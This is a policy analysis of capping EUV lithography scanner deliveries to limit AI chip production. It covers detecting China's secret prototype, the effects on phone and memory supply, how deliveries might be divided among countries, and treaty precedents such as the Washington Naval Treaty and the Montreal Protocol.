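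The Shenzhen team has obtained second-hand ASML parts in similar ways. According to Reuters, intermediary companies sometimes hide the final buyer. The prototype also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Auctions in China were still selling older ASML equipment in October 2025. Customs officers can catch such purchases only if the parts cross a border and the paperwork describes them correctly.

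Another weakness of financial records is that nobody may look at them in time. *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026) reports that Aishengna, the maker of China's immersion DUV scanners, had about $1 billion in registered capital from 2023 but was little known until its machines drew attention in July 2026. Analysts could search company registers for new toolmakers with unusually large capital, though a government could avoid detection by funding the work through an existing institute.

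Recruitment gives the earliest warning because a toolmaker needs experienced people before it can build anything. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts whose skills a secret AI or chip project would need. But European privacy law limits ASML's ability to track its former employees, and some of those who joined the Shenzhen project work under false names. Recruitment will also become a weaker sign as Chinese engineers train their own successors.

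Satellites work best when analysts already know where to look. Researchers at CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, studied a new assembly hall at Natanz, an Iranian nuclear site, and dated the start of construction to between 30 August and 14 September 2020. Software counted vehicles in 84 satellite images and found nine times as many over the next three months (Defense One, 2021).

A new fab would be at least as visible as that hall, but China already has advanced fabs and could install secret EUV scanners in one of them. Power use would not reveal a prototype either, since an EUV scanner draws only about a megawatt, no more than many ordinary factories use. Extra hydrogen deliveries could be a clue, but other machines in a fab use hydrogen too.

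Masks and photoresist are more specific to EUV. If a Chinese fab that claimed to use only DUV ordered EUV masks or resist in quantity, inspectors would have good reason to ask why. But a laboratory needs so little of both that its orders could pass as research.

Whistleblowers can reveal what is inside a building, which the other sources cannot. The parties could reward them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, by paying 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. But Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government might keep employees from contacting anyone. In the Chinese programme, managers isolate teams from one another and restrict phone use in the more sensitive ones.

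Such secrecy becomes harder to maintain as a programme grows. According to Stanciuc, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein told the Financial Times that China's DUV effort requires thousands of suppliers and customers to work together. Intelligence agencies could also use sting operations to find people willing to break the rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes such operations against secret AI projects. For scanners, an agent could pose as a dealer in used EUV mirrors.

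### How a finished chip reveals its scanner

Analysts can also take a chip apart to learn how the fab printed it. They remove the packaging, strip away the layers, and photograph each one with an electron microscope. The spacing of transistors and wires shows which generation of process the fab used. Multipatterning can also leave traces, such as gaps that alternate between wide and narrow, or long straight lines with separate cuts. A single EUV exposure of the same layer would not leave these marks.

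The best-known case is Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. Huawei advertised the phone's satellite calling but said nothing about the power of its processor. TechInsights, a Canadian company that analyses chips, bought the phone and found within 24 hours that the processor showed signs of SMIC's 7-nanometre process. Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) reported the result on 5 September, about a week after sales began.

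SMIC probably started on the first of these wafers about half a year before TechInsights examined the phone, because an advanced wafer spends around three months in a fab and Huawei then had to package the chips, build the phones and ship them.

SMIC made its 7-nanometre processor with multipatterning, not a secret EUV scanner, as James explains in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*. TSMC and Intel had used the same method for their own 7-nanometre chips. James thinks it could take SMIC to 5 nanometres and perhaps 3. Fine features alone therefore do not prove that a fab has EUV, and analysts also have to look for marks of multipatterning.

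As long as China has no registered EUV scanners, one Chinese chip with clear signs of EUV printing would be strong evidence of an undeclared machine. If the agreement gave China some of ASML's scanners, the same chip would not be evidence of one, because a declared machine might have printed it. A teardown also cannot show how many scanners a country has.

Analysts need a chip to take apart, but a government could keep its secret AI chips off the market. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would supervise the destruction of broken AI chips. They could open a few of them first, but would still miss chips in undeclared data centres.

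### The Shenzhen prototype as a test

The table illustrates these signs with China's prototype EUV scanner, listing what outsiders could have learned about the programme and from whom. Every row except the last draws on Reuters' investigation.

| When | What outsiders could have known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | China was offering large bonuses to chip experts working abroad | Government policy documents |
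| From 2020 | Huawei's recruiters were approaching ASML staff in the Netherlands | The employees themselves |
| March 2025 | The Changchun Institute of Optics was offering lithography researchers "uncapped" salaries | The institute's website |
| April 2025 | China was recruiting staff from Western high-tech companies | A Dutch intelligence report |
| December 2025 | A prototype had existed since early that year | People with knowledge of the project |
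| October 2026 | China was developing EUV lithography | Richard Yu of Huawei |

The early signs suggested that the programme was large, but not how far it had progressed. In April 2025, around the time the team finished its machine, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about commercial scanners, but his public remarks did not suggest that a prototype was so close.

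The public learned of the machine up to eleven months after its completion. Reuters relied on insiders to establish that it existed, and added details from patents, job advertisements and auction listings. No public account credits satellites or customs data with the discovery. Yu's confirmation, reported in WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026), came ten months after the Reuters report.

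Intelligence agencies may have known sooner and kept quiet. Even so, one prominent China watcher suggested that the project was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). The delay would not have undermined a cap, because the prototype had not printed any chips. A ten-month delay in finding a pilot line of five 250-watt scanners would have been worse, because those scanners could make about 0.8 gigawatts of AI chips in that time.

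### Inspections of toolmakers

An agreement could require each party to declare every company and institute that develops scanners or their main components, including those whose work is still in the laboratory. An undeclared prototype would then be a violation even if it had never exposed a wafer, so foreign governments would not have to prove that a hidden machine was making chips.

Declarations alone would not be enough to find unregistered scanners. Nuclear inspectors learned this when they missed secret facilities, and Baker reports that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments responded with stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, which make it much easier for inspectors to visit suspicious sites that a country has not declared. National intelligence agencies provide many of the tips about such sites. Baker found no known major failure of the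 strengthened system.

Scanner inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice. Wasil and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a country request such a "challenge inspection" if it suspects a violation. They also note that the New START nuclear treaty allowed 18 inspections a year. Eighteen inspections would cover the ten or so best-known Chinese companies and institutes developing scanners and leave some for unexpected sites.

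Scanners suit this kind of inspection because they take so long to move. Inspectors could give the host a week or two to cover unrelated secrets and still expect to find any unregistered scanner. If the host refused entry, that would not prove it was hiding a scanner, but it would give the other parties a reason to respond.

At a declared toolmaker, inspectors would mainly count machines. They could use the IAEA's design information verification method, which compares a building with its plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using it to check data centres for hidden rooms, and it would work for an assembly hall too. Inspectors could also watch the gates, as they would at a fab. Each new machine would be registered before it left the plant, as ASML's would be.

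The same rules would have to apply to ASML, Nikon and Canon. ASML would be very reluctant to admit Chinese officials to its laboratories, and Chinese toolmakers would worry about revealing which foreign parts they use. Confining routine visits to assembly halls and gates would protect most of these secrets, but inspectors would then depend on tips to find work hidden in a laboratory.

### How much warning the parties would get

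Warning time is the gap between when a programme is first detected and when its output becomes significant. The next table uses 1 gigawatt of AI chips a year as the threshold for a strict cap and 9 gigawatts for a freeze. It assumes that China starts delivering 250-watt scanners at the beginning of 2031, makes 5 in the first year and 20 a year after that, and takes six months to install each one.

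| First detection | Warning before 1 GW a year | Warning before 9 GW a year |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, in December 2025 | 6½ years | 8½ years |
| Deliveries to a fab, found after six months | 1 year | 3 years |
| Teardown of the first chips on sale | 6 months | 2½ years |

In the last row, the first chips go on sale a year after the first delivery, which allows time for installation, production and packaging. If AI helped China start deliveries in 2028 instead, the prototype would give three years' less warning, but the other rows would not change.

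The parties would need enough warning to investigate, negotiate and apply pressure. The pressure alone could take more than a year to work, because losing ASML's service harms a chipmaker only gradually. All three kinds of detection would give the parties enough time to act before a large fleet was running, but only discovering the prototype would let them stop a pilot line from reaching 1 gigawatt a year.

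That early warning comes only once, because after China had a proven design, it could build a second, secret set of scanners without another long period of development. The parties might not notice these scanners until they were in a fab or had produced a finished chip. A strict cap would therefore need permanent inspections at Chinese toolmakers, whereas intelligence and teardowns might be enough to sustain a freeze for some years.

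## Effects on phones, computers and other chips not used for AI

A cap on EUV scanners can't target AI accelerators alone, because chipmakers also use the scanners to make processors for phones, laptops and servers, chips that route network data, and much of the world's DRAM. The effect on these other products depends on how much of the capacity AI already uses and how much more AI companies will pay for it than other buyers.

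### How EUV capacity divides among uses

Chipmakers do not publish wafer passes by product, but TSMC's revenue is a rough guide for logic chips. 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 results call, breaks down wafer revenue by process. TSMC also reports that high-performance computing brought in 68 per cent of its revenue and phones 21 per cent, but the high-performance computing category includes ordinary computer and server processors.

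SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will use just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026, counting accelerators, network chips and the processors that run alongside the accelerators. Apple takes most of the 2-nanometre output, according to Patel. Nvidia still makes its Blackwell accelerators on a version of the 5-nanometre process, so AI's share of that process must be large, but the table's range for it is an assumption.

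| TSMC process | Share of wafer revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Share used for AI | AI's part of wafer revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 8% | about 10% (assumed) | 1% |
| 3 nm | 33% | 60% | 20% |
| 5 nm | 28% | 50–70% (assumed) | 14–20% |
| All three | 69% | 50–58% | 35–40% |

If the number of EUV passes per dollar of revenue is about the same in each process, AI chips account for 50 to 58 per cent of TSMC's passes. Samsung and Intel also have EUV scanners but print few AI chips. If they make a fifth of the world's logic passes, AI's share of logic passes worldwide is 40 to 47 per cent.

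SemiAnalysis calculates that a 25 per cent fall in sales of consumer devices would free 7 per cent of the world's DRAM, equal to nearly 80 per cent of the demand for high-bandwidth memory. High-bandwidth memory therefore makes up about 9 per cent of DRAM measured in bits. But it needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so it takes up 23 to 28 per cent of DRAM wafers. AI servers also use ordinary DRAM, which might bring AI's share of DRAM wafers to between 25 and 40 per cent.

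The next table combines the two on the assumption that logic chips account for 70 per cent of all EUV passes. Logic's share of ASML's system sales in 2025 was 66 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. The assumed share of passes is slightly higher because many of the memory makers' new scanners are not yet running.

| Use | Share of the world's EUV passes |
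|---|---|
| AI accelerators and other AI logic | 28–33% |
| Memory for AI | 8–12% |
| Logic for phones, computers and everything else | 37–42% |
| Memory for everything else | 18–22% |

By this method, AI uses 36 to 45 per cent of EUV capacity. Patel's figures give a wider range. The 28 gigawatts of AI chips that the world may add in 2026 would need 56 million passes, which is 30 per cent of what 314 scanners can do at his rate and 53 per cent at the average 2022 rate. Memory accounts for about two-fifths of AI's passes in his figures and about a quarter in the table, partly because he describes Rubin, which carries 50 per cent more high-bandwidth memory than the Blackwell chips that still outsell it.

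AI therefore probably uses between a third and a half of the world's EUV capacity, and other products use the rest.

### Why AI buyers would win the bidding

The main objection to a general cap is that AI companies would outbid other chip buyers for scarce capacity, so the cap would reduce the supply of phones and computers first and slow AI only later.

AI companies can pay higher prices for wafers because chip production is a small part of their costs. If TSMC charged $10,000 more for each of the 55,000 3-nanometre wafers needed for a gigawatt of data centre capacity, that capacity would cost $550 million more, or about 1 per cent. A 3-nanometre wafer can hold about 600 working phone processors, so the same increase would add about $17 to the cost of each phone. Apple could absorb that on a $1,000 phone, but a company selling mid-range phones might choose an older processor.

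The table shows how long the AI industry could keep increasing its use of scanners by taking capacity from other products. It assumes that the parties freeze the number of scanners when all of them are busy, and that this use grows 1.8-fold a year, the recent growth rate of AI chip sales measured in power. It leaves out gains in throughput, which would give both AI and other products more time.

| AI's share of EUV passes at the start | Months until AI takes half of the other products' capacity | Months until it takes all of it |
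|---|---|---|
| One third | 14 | 22 |
| 40 per cent | 11 | 19 |
| One half | 8 | 14 |

In the middle case, phones, computers and ordinary servers would lose half their EUV capacity in less than a year, while AI grew as if there were no cap.

In practice the shift would be slower and less complete. Patel says that chipmakers cannot quickly convert a fab from logic to DRAM, or back, because each needs different machines. TSMC also does not simply sell to the highest bidder. *台积电2026年Q2营收402亿美元超预期，毛利率67.7%但AI叙事难满意* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, says TSMC has kept prices stable to preserve long-term relationships. SemiAnalysis says TSMC gives AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics, but Patel adds that TSMC is keener to supply ordinary server processors than AI accelerators because it expects steadier growth from them.

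### The memory shortage of 2026

A memory shortage has already made phones more expensive to make. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, and demand from AI then grew faster than they could respond. Patel said in March 2026 that ordinary DRAM had risen from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12. An iPhone has about 12 gigabytes, so its memory cost Apple roughly $100 more. A phone with 4 gigabytes that sells for $150 would cost about $34 more to make.

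Companies shipped 255.3 million phones in the third quarter of 2026, about 72 million fewer than a year earlier, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) by the market research firm IDC. IDC blames memory costs and expects no recovery before 2028. Singh (2026), in *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline*, reports that IDC's competitor Counterpoint Research counted a fall of 20 per cent, to the lowest level in 14 years.

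Only Apple and Samsung gained market share, Rojas (2026) reported in *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*. Other companies raised prices, put less memory in their phones and dropped their least profitable models, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). Buyers of cheap phones therefore lost the most.

Meanwhile, TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing rose 22 per cent in one quarter. AI companies were short of memory too, but they kept growing while phone makers shrank, which is consistent with the objection.

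The shortage is still an imperfect model of an EUV cap. Patel attributes it to a lack of fab buildings rather than scanners. Flash memory, which stores a phone's photos and apps, also became more expensive, even though fabs make it without EUV. So some of the harm to the phone market would have happened no matter how many scanners ASML delivered.

The episode also shows a limit to how far AI companies can outbid other buyers. By early 2026, ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that it was about as profitable as high-bandwidth memory, which was sold at prices fixed earlier by contract. Memory makers therefore had less reason to convert more wafers to high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis expects that AI companies will have to offer more in their contracts for 2027. Higher prices for ordinary chips can thus protect their supply, but only because consumers pay those prices.

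A cap could prolong this shortage. Patel expects the new memory fabs to ease it significantly only from late 2027 or 2028, and they will need scanners. A cap on deliveries that began in 2027 would limit the supply of scanners just as the buildings were ready for them.

### How much capacity is left to take

Patel argues that AI has already taken what chip capacity it can from phones and personal computers, which used to account for most of the chip industry. He says Apple used the vast majority of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2025 and is now moving to 2 nanometres, while AI chips take its place. SemiAnalysis describes the same shift in TSMC's revenue, with the share from phones falling from 46 to 29 per cent. By late 2026 that share was 21 per cent. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK hynix. Patel thinks it is "sort of impossible" for much more capacity to move to AI, and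 that AI can therefore grow only if the industry builds more.

If he is right, a cap would slow AI almost at once and the outbidding objection would be much weaker. His claim fits the 3-nanometre process, where SemiAnalysis expects AI to use 86 per cent of output in 2027. But phone processors that move to 2 nanometres still need EUV scanners, with about as many passes per wafer as at 3 nanometres. AI companies could bid for that capacity too once they have designed chips for 2 nanometres.

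SemiAnalysis expected phone makers to still use 437,000 wafers at 3 nanometres in 2026. It calculated that a quarter of these could make about 700,000 Rubin accelerators instead, if there were enough memory and packaging. All 437,000 would supply the 3-nanometre logic for about 8 gigawatts of AI computing capacity, more than a quarter of what the world may add in 2026.

Memory makers could shift still more capacity from consumer devices to AI. Patel says in the same interview that consumer devices account for more than half of memory demand, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no capacity is left to shift. His firm's written estimates imply that they account for only about 28 per cent of DRAM demand. He may have been including flash memory, a larger share of which goes to phones and computers. Even 28 per cent of DRAM is three times the capacity of all high-bandwidth memory, though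 converting it to high-bandwidth memory would yield only a third or a quarter as many bits.

His phone forecast also overstated how fast the shift would happen. He thought sales might fall from 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. The industry shipped more than 255 million in the third quarter alone, and IANS reports that Counterpoint expects declines of 13.9 per cent in 2026 and 6 per cent in 2027. Phone makers still use a good deal of capacity that they could lose to AI, so a general cap would probably hurt them for a year or more before it held AI back.

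### Ways to protect other chips

The parties could set quotas by end use, for example by allowing AI no more than 40 per cent of each country's EUV passes. Inspectors would need to know which product was on every wafer, so they would have to match the scanner's counts to the masks it used and learn what each design is for. The boundaries between uses would cause disputes. Amazon makes both its Graviton server processors and its Trainium AI chips at 3 nanometres, and a Graviton can run a shop's website or prepare data for an AI model. Negotiators would also have to classify the chips in robots and self-driving cars.

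Memory would be even harder to sort by use. High-bandwidth memory is easy to recognise because its makers stack the chips, but an ordinary DRAM chip could be meant for a phone or an AI server. Each Vera processor in Nvidia's newest servers comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, as much as 128 iPhones. To find out where DRAM chips go, inspectors would have to follow them from the fab to the companies that assemble servers.

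Alternatively, the parties could reserve capacity for non-AI chips and let AI companies compete for the rest. Inspectors could then concentrate on checking what was on the reserved wafers and who bought the chips, and would not need details of Nvidia's or Google's designs. But someone would have to decide how much capacity to reserve, and demand for non-AI chips changes over time. Phone makers cut their orders in 2026, so part of a reserve based on 2025 demand would have stood idle. Letting AI companies use the idle capacity would give fabs a reason to understate phone demand.

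A separate limit on AI chips would address the problem most directly. If the parties limited AI chip production to 12 gigawatts a year, which takes about 41 scanners at Patel's rate, other products could use all the remaining scanners, which is more than they have now.

Inspectors would need to know how many accelerators each chipmaker produced and how powerful they were. They could count the accelerators at the packaging plants that join processors to memory. Huxiu reports that TSMC has more than 90 per cent of the world's capacity for the main packaging method, though SemiAnalysis notes that ASE, Amkor and Intel offer alternatives. The parties would have to define an AI chip, and designers would try to keep their chips just below the threshold. Under a limit on accelerators, registering scanners would still help inspectors find fabs that made uncounted chips, and capping scanner deliveries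 would restrict how fast a country could expand production if it left the agreement.

The parties could also accept higher prices for phones and computers. This would require no information beyond what the scanner cap already needs, and governments that feared a catastrophe from AI might consider the higher prices a minor harm by comparison. People can keep a phone or laptop for another year. But many buyers of cheap phones live in countries that have no EUV scanners and might have no say in the negotiations.

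### Chips that do not need EUV

The cap would not directly affect most chips. Fabs use older processes to make the controllers that run car engines, brakes and washing machines, the power chips in chargers and electric motors, and most sensors and industrial electronics. Chips for cars and chips for connected devices such as smart meters each brought in only 4 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

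Older processes account for a larger share of wafers than of revenue because their wafers are cheaper. 虎嗅网 reports that TSMC shipped 4.3 million wafers in the second quarter of 2026, at an average of $9,271 each, and earned 23 per cent of its revenue from processes older than 7 nanometres. If those older wafers sold for $4,000 on average, TSMC shipped about 2.3 million of them, more than half the total.

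Some products in these sectors use advanced chips. Some of MediaTek's car processors use a 3-nanometre process, and Tesla has ordered its next self-driving chips from Samsung and TSMC. A car's screens and driver-assistance systems also need DRAM, so carmakers would pay more for memory under a cap even if all their other chips came from old fabs.

A shortage can also spread to older chips when companies convert the fabs that make them. Patel says Micron, desperate for space, bought a fab in Taiwan that had been making less advanced chips. An EUV cap might encourage more such deals if memory makers went back to immersion DUV scanners, because these companies would then compete with the makers of car and industrial chips for buildings and machines.

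## Dividing capped deliveries among countries and chipmakers

A cap on deliveries would leave some chipmakers without scanners they have already ordered, so the parties would need a rule for deciding whose orders go unfilled. ASML and its customers now divide the machines by contract, and governments do not set the shares, except through the export ban that bars sales to China.

### Who receives scanners now

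ASML (2026) reported €38.8 billion of unfilled orders at the end of 2025. According to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, finance chief Dassen told analysts in January that EUV scanners made up about €25.5 billion of that. An average EUV scanner brought in about €242 million in 2025, so the orders covered roughly 105 machines. Under a cap of 30 deliveries a year, the last customer in the queue would have waited three and a half years.

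The queue has probably grown since. ASML stopped publishing its new orders in 2026, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, but by July customers had settled most of the EUV orders for 2027, according to 芯东西's *光刻机卖爆！阿斯麦：中国市场很稳，英特尔是No.1* (2026). Customers' long-term prepayments rose from €3.37 billion to €9.3 billion in the first nine months of the year, and scanners arrive 12 to 18 months after they are ordered, according to 虎嗅网's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026). A cap introduced with less than 18 months' notice would therefore break contracts that customers had partly paid for.

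ASML does not publish EUV deliveries by country. Its quarterly results for 2026 give sales of all machine types, and the third-quarter figures also include service.

| Quarter of 2026 | South Korea | Taiwan | China | United States, Japan and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (machines) | 45% | 23% | 19% | 13% |
| Second (machines) | 43% | 30% | 14% | 13% |
| Third (all sales) | 31% | 32% | 23% | 14% |

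South Korea was the largest market for new machines in the third quarter, ahead of Taiwan and China, according to *ASML "2028년까지 반도체 장비 공급 부족"…韓 최대 시장* (박, 2026). Excluding sales to China, South Korea accounted for just over half of machine sales in the first half of the year and Taiwan for about a third.

South Korea's large share reflects the boom in memory. Memory makers accounted for 34 per cent of ASML's machine sales in 2025 but about 50 per cent in the first half of 2026. If the parties divided 30 scanners in proportion to 2025 sales, logic makers would get 20 and memory makers 10, whereas each group would get 15 using the 2026 figures.

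### Five rules applied to 30 scanners

Suppose the parties allow 30 deliveries in 2027, when ASML plans to make about 85 low-NA scanners. The next table shows how many each country might receive under five rules. The top row splits ASML's planned output among countries in proportion to their shares of the machines sold in 2025, excluding China. The two rows for a freeze use sales figures from 2025 and the first half of 2026, also excluding China. The remaining rows are illustrations.

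| Rule | Taiwan | South Korea | United States | Japan and others | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap (85 scanners) | 28 | 32 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Freeze at 2025 shares | 10 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Freeze at early 2026 shares | 9 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| One new scanner for each one retired | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed quotas by country | 8 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Auction closed to China | 14 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
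| Tradable permits, starting from the quotas | 11 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Freezing present shares would need the least negotiation, but the shares depend on the base year. If the parties chose early 2026 instead of 2025, South Korea would get five more scanners a year, taken mostly from the allotments of the United States and Japan. The parties would also have to decide whether to count a scanner toward the country where it is installed or its owner's home country. The two can differ, since TSMC and Samsung are building fabs in the United States, and the American company Micron makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan.

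Replacing scanners one for one favours whoever owns the most old machines. TSMC said in 2020 that it had about half of the world's EUV scanners, so the table gives Taiwan half. Because ASML's current model is faster than the previous one, 30 replacements could still add as much capacity as nine new scanners. To prevent that growth, the parties would have to require owners to retire 43 old machines for 30 new ones. Chipmakers have given up only 26 EUV scanners since 2010, so they might not use all the permitted deliveries.

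Fixed quotas could follow any formula the parties accept, and each government would propose the one that favored it. Taiwan could point to its output, South Korea to its recent orders, the United States to the companies that design the chips, and China to its population. Quotas based on need would encourage exaggeration, because a higher forecast would bring more scanners. Gore-Langton reports that customers already keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need.

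An auction would send scanners to the chipmakers that expect to earn the most from them, which in 2026 means TSMC and the makers of high-bandwidth memory. Companies that print phone processors or ordinary DRAM would lose, as would fabs that depend on subsidies. The parties would probably have to exclude Chinese bidders or limit their purchases, because a determined Chinese government could otherwise buy a whole year's supply. At the second quarter's average price of €230 million each, 30 scanners cost €6.9 billion, only a little more than Chinese companies are thought to have spent on immersion DUV scanners in 2024.

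Tradable permits let a country profit from its share of the machines without receiving them. In the table, China sells its five permits, three to Taiwan and two to South Korea, because the other parties will not let it take delivery. The United States and Japan keep theirs because their governments want fabs at home. A large chipmaker might buy permits just to keep them from a rival. The parties could discourage this by making permits lapse after two years and limiting how many one company may hold.

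### ASML, newcomers and governments that subsidise fabs

ASML would lose 55 sales in the example year, but it could recover much of the income by raising prices. Its gross margin was 57.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. If EUV scanners earn about the same margin, ASML would have to charge roughly €470 million for each of 30 scanners to match the gross profit on 85 at €230 million. That would add about €840 million to the cost of the three and a half scanners needed for a gigawatt of AI chips a year. AI companies could easily pay this, since it is about 2 per cent of the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity. ASML's main customers have already agreed to higher prices, which will take effect partly in 2027 and more fully in 2028.

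An auction of permits would move this extra money from ASML to governments, so the company would have reason to prefer a freeze that let it set its own prices. Its suppliers have less to gain from either policy. Zeiss would sell mirrors for 30 new scanners instead of 85 and might lay off workers whose skills take years to replace. Service and upgrades, which brought ASML €3.3 billion in the third quarter, would continue under any of the rules unless the parties also restricted upgrades.

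Newcomers fare worst under rules based on past purchases. Japan's Rapidus is trying to enter 2-nanometre production with large government subsidies. A fab that processes 25,000 wafers a month, with 20 EUV layers on each, needs about ten scanners at Patel's rate. Under a freeze at 2025 shares, Japan would share four scanners a year with Belgium and other countries, and Rapidus would compete with Micron's Japanese fab for them. If scanners went only to owners who retired old ones, Rapidus would have to buy used machines from its competitors and retire them to qualify for new ones. The parties could set aside two or three deliveries a year for companies with few or no scanners, but existing chipmakers might create subsidiaries to claim them.

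Governments have promised tens of billions of dollars for new fabs, partly because they fear depending on Taiwan, which China claims and might blockade or invade. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing. A freeze would leave some of these fabs half empty and keep most production where it is now. The parties could ease the problem by allowing owners to move registered scanners between countries, which would not increase the world's total capacity. TSMC could then equip its Arizona fabs with machines from Taiwan. But each move would lose months of output, and many people in Taiwan believe that its chip industry gives other countries a reason to defend it.

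### Warship tonnage and ozone-depleting chemicals

Governments have divided a capped quantity before, and two cases show how much the treatment of latecomers matters.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American total but accepted 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew it would settle for 60. The limits still benefited Japan, which could not have kept up with American shipyards and was already spending about a third of its national budget on its navy.

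The treaty gave Japan no way to earn a larger share, and resentment of the ratio helped its opponents in Tokyo. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Germany and the Soviet Union had never joined. In a separate 1935 agreement, Britain allowed Germany a fleet of up to 35 per cent of British tonnage, which legitimised German rearmament.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not provide for inspectors to measure ships. Japan and Italy built cruisers well above its 10,000-ton limit, and their rivals could not prove it. The treaty also did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in cruisers instead of battleships until a second treaty limited cruiser fleets in 1930. An EUV cap that ignored immersion DUV scanners would similarly leave chipmakers free to add capacity with those scanners.

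The Montreal Protocol of 1987 instead based countries' limits on their past production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrial countries had to freeze both at 1986 levels, then cut them, at first by half and later almost to zero. Under certain conditions, countries could count factories already under construction towards their baselines, which helped the Soviet Union. A similar rule for chips would benefit Rapidus. Producers could also transfer part of their allowance to another country.

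Developing countries that used little of the chemicals received ten extra years to comply and could increase their use up to 0.3 kilograms per person. China and India still didn't join until 1991 and 1992, after the richer parties had agreed to a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, which made staying out less attractive.

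People cheated under this treaty too. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States and Europe in the 1990s, when developing countries could still make them legally. After 2012, emissions of one banned CFC rose again, and scientists later used air measurements to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the findings became public. Air sampling could not reveal a hidden scanner, so an EUV agreement would depend more on inspections.

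The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because companies could replace CFCs with good substitutes and keep making refrigerators. But a good substitute for EUV scanners would undermine a cap on them, because chipmakers could use it to add leading-edge capacity. The protocol is therefore a better model for bringing in latecomers than for limiting production afterwards.

### What could persuade China to join

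A freeze sets China's share at zero. If it also made a scanner built in China a violation, China would be worse off than under the present ban. It would then have no reason to sign unless the other parties offered something in return, such as scanners, chips or limits on their own production.

At Patel's rate, five scanners a year would raise China's annual AI chip capacity by about 1.5 gigawatts each year. After four years, its 20 machines could make about 6 gigawatts of AI chips a year. The security objection is that Chinese engineers could study the machines and would keep that knowledge even if China left the agreement and lost ASML's service.

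The nuclear industry has faced the same problem. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium, runs a plant in New Mexico under "black box" rules, which let American staff operate its centrifuges without learning how to make them. Scanners would be harder to seal, because a chipmaker needs to understand how its machine behaves to get good yields. Secrecy can also fail, as it did in the 1970s when Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to build nuclear weapons. A safer version would put China's scanners in a jointly run fab in a third country, such as Singapore. Chinese companies would own the output, and ASML's staff would keep control of the machines. But China would then depend on another government to let the chips leave.

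Finished chips would reveal less about how to make more. If the parties guaranteed China a fifth of the 28 gigawatts the world may add in 2026, it would receive 5.6 gigawatts a year, almost as much as 20 scanners could make. The security objection is more immediate, because China could use the chips for weapons research or military AI as soon as they arrived. The other parties could stop later deliveries, and the chips would eventually wear out, but China might already have trained the systems those parties feared. China would also have doubts about relying on foreign chips. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. China would find a guarantee more convincing if deliveries stayed a year ahead of its obligations.

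Limits on everyone else could benefit China more than either. With 30 deliveries a year from 2027, the world would have about 470 EUV scanners at the end of 2030, instead of the roughly 760 that ASML's plans imply. China's rivals would give up the capacity to make about 85 gigawatts of AI chips a year, and no technology would cross China's border. Japan gained something similar in 1922. The United States and its partners could object on security grounds that they would be giving up part of their lead while China kept expanding production with immersion DUV scanners. They would probably insist on counting chips made with those scanners too.

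China would still be unlikely to accept a zero share for long. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, dismissed Chinese scanner makers as a competitive threat because they had made little progress and lacked drive, according to 财新网's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). A treaty that permanently excluded China would give those companies more drive.

One compromise would give China a quota of five scanners a year, but it would have to build them itself, register them and open them to inspection. Until it could build them, it could sell the permits. If each sold for €240 million, the amount by which ASML would have to raise its price to preserve its profit, China would earn €1.2 billion a year. The other parties would transfer no EUV technology, and China would not have to promise never to develop any. China could spend the money on lithography research, so the other parties might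 object to paying a rival. But China already funds that research generously, and the other parties would gain access to its toolmakers in exchange.

Negotiators would also have to settle who moves first. China would want deliveries to fall before it admitted inspectors, while the United States would want inspections before it gave up any scanners. Limits on deliveries could safely come first because the other parties could lift them within months if China refused to admit inspectors, and because China could track the fall in deliveries through ASML's published sales.
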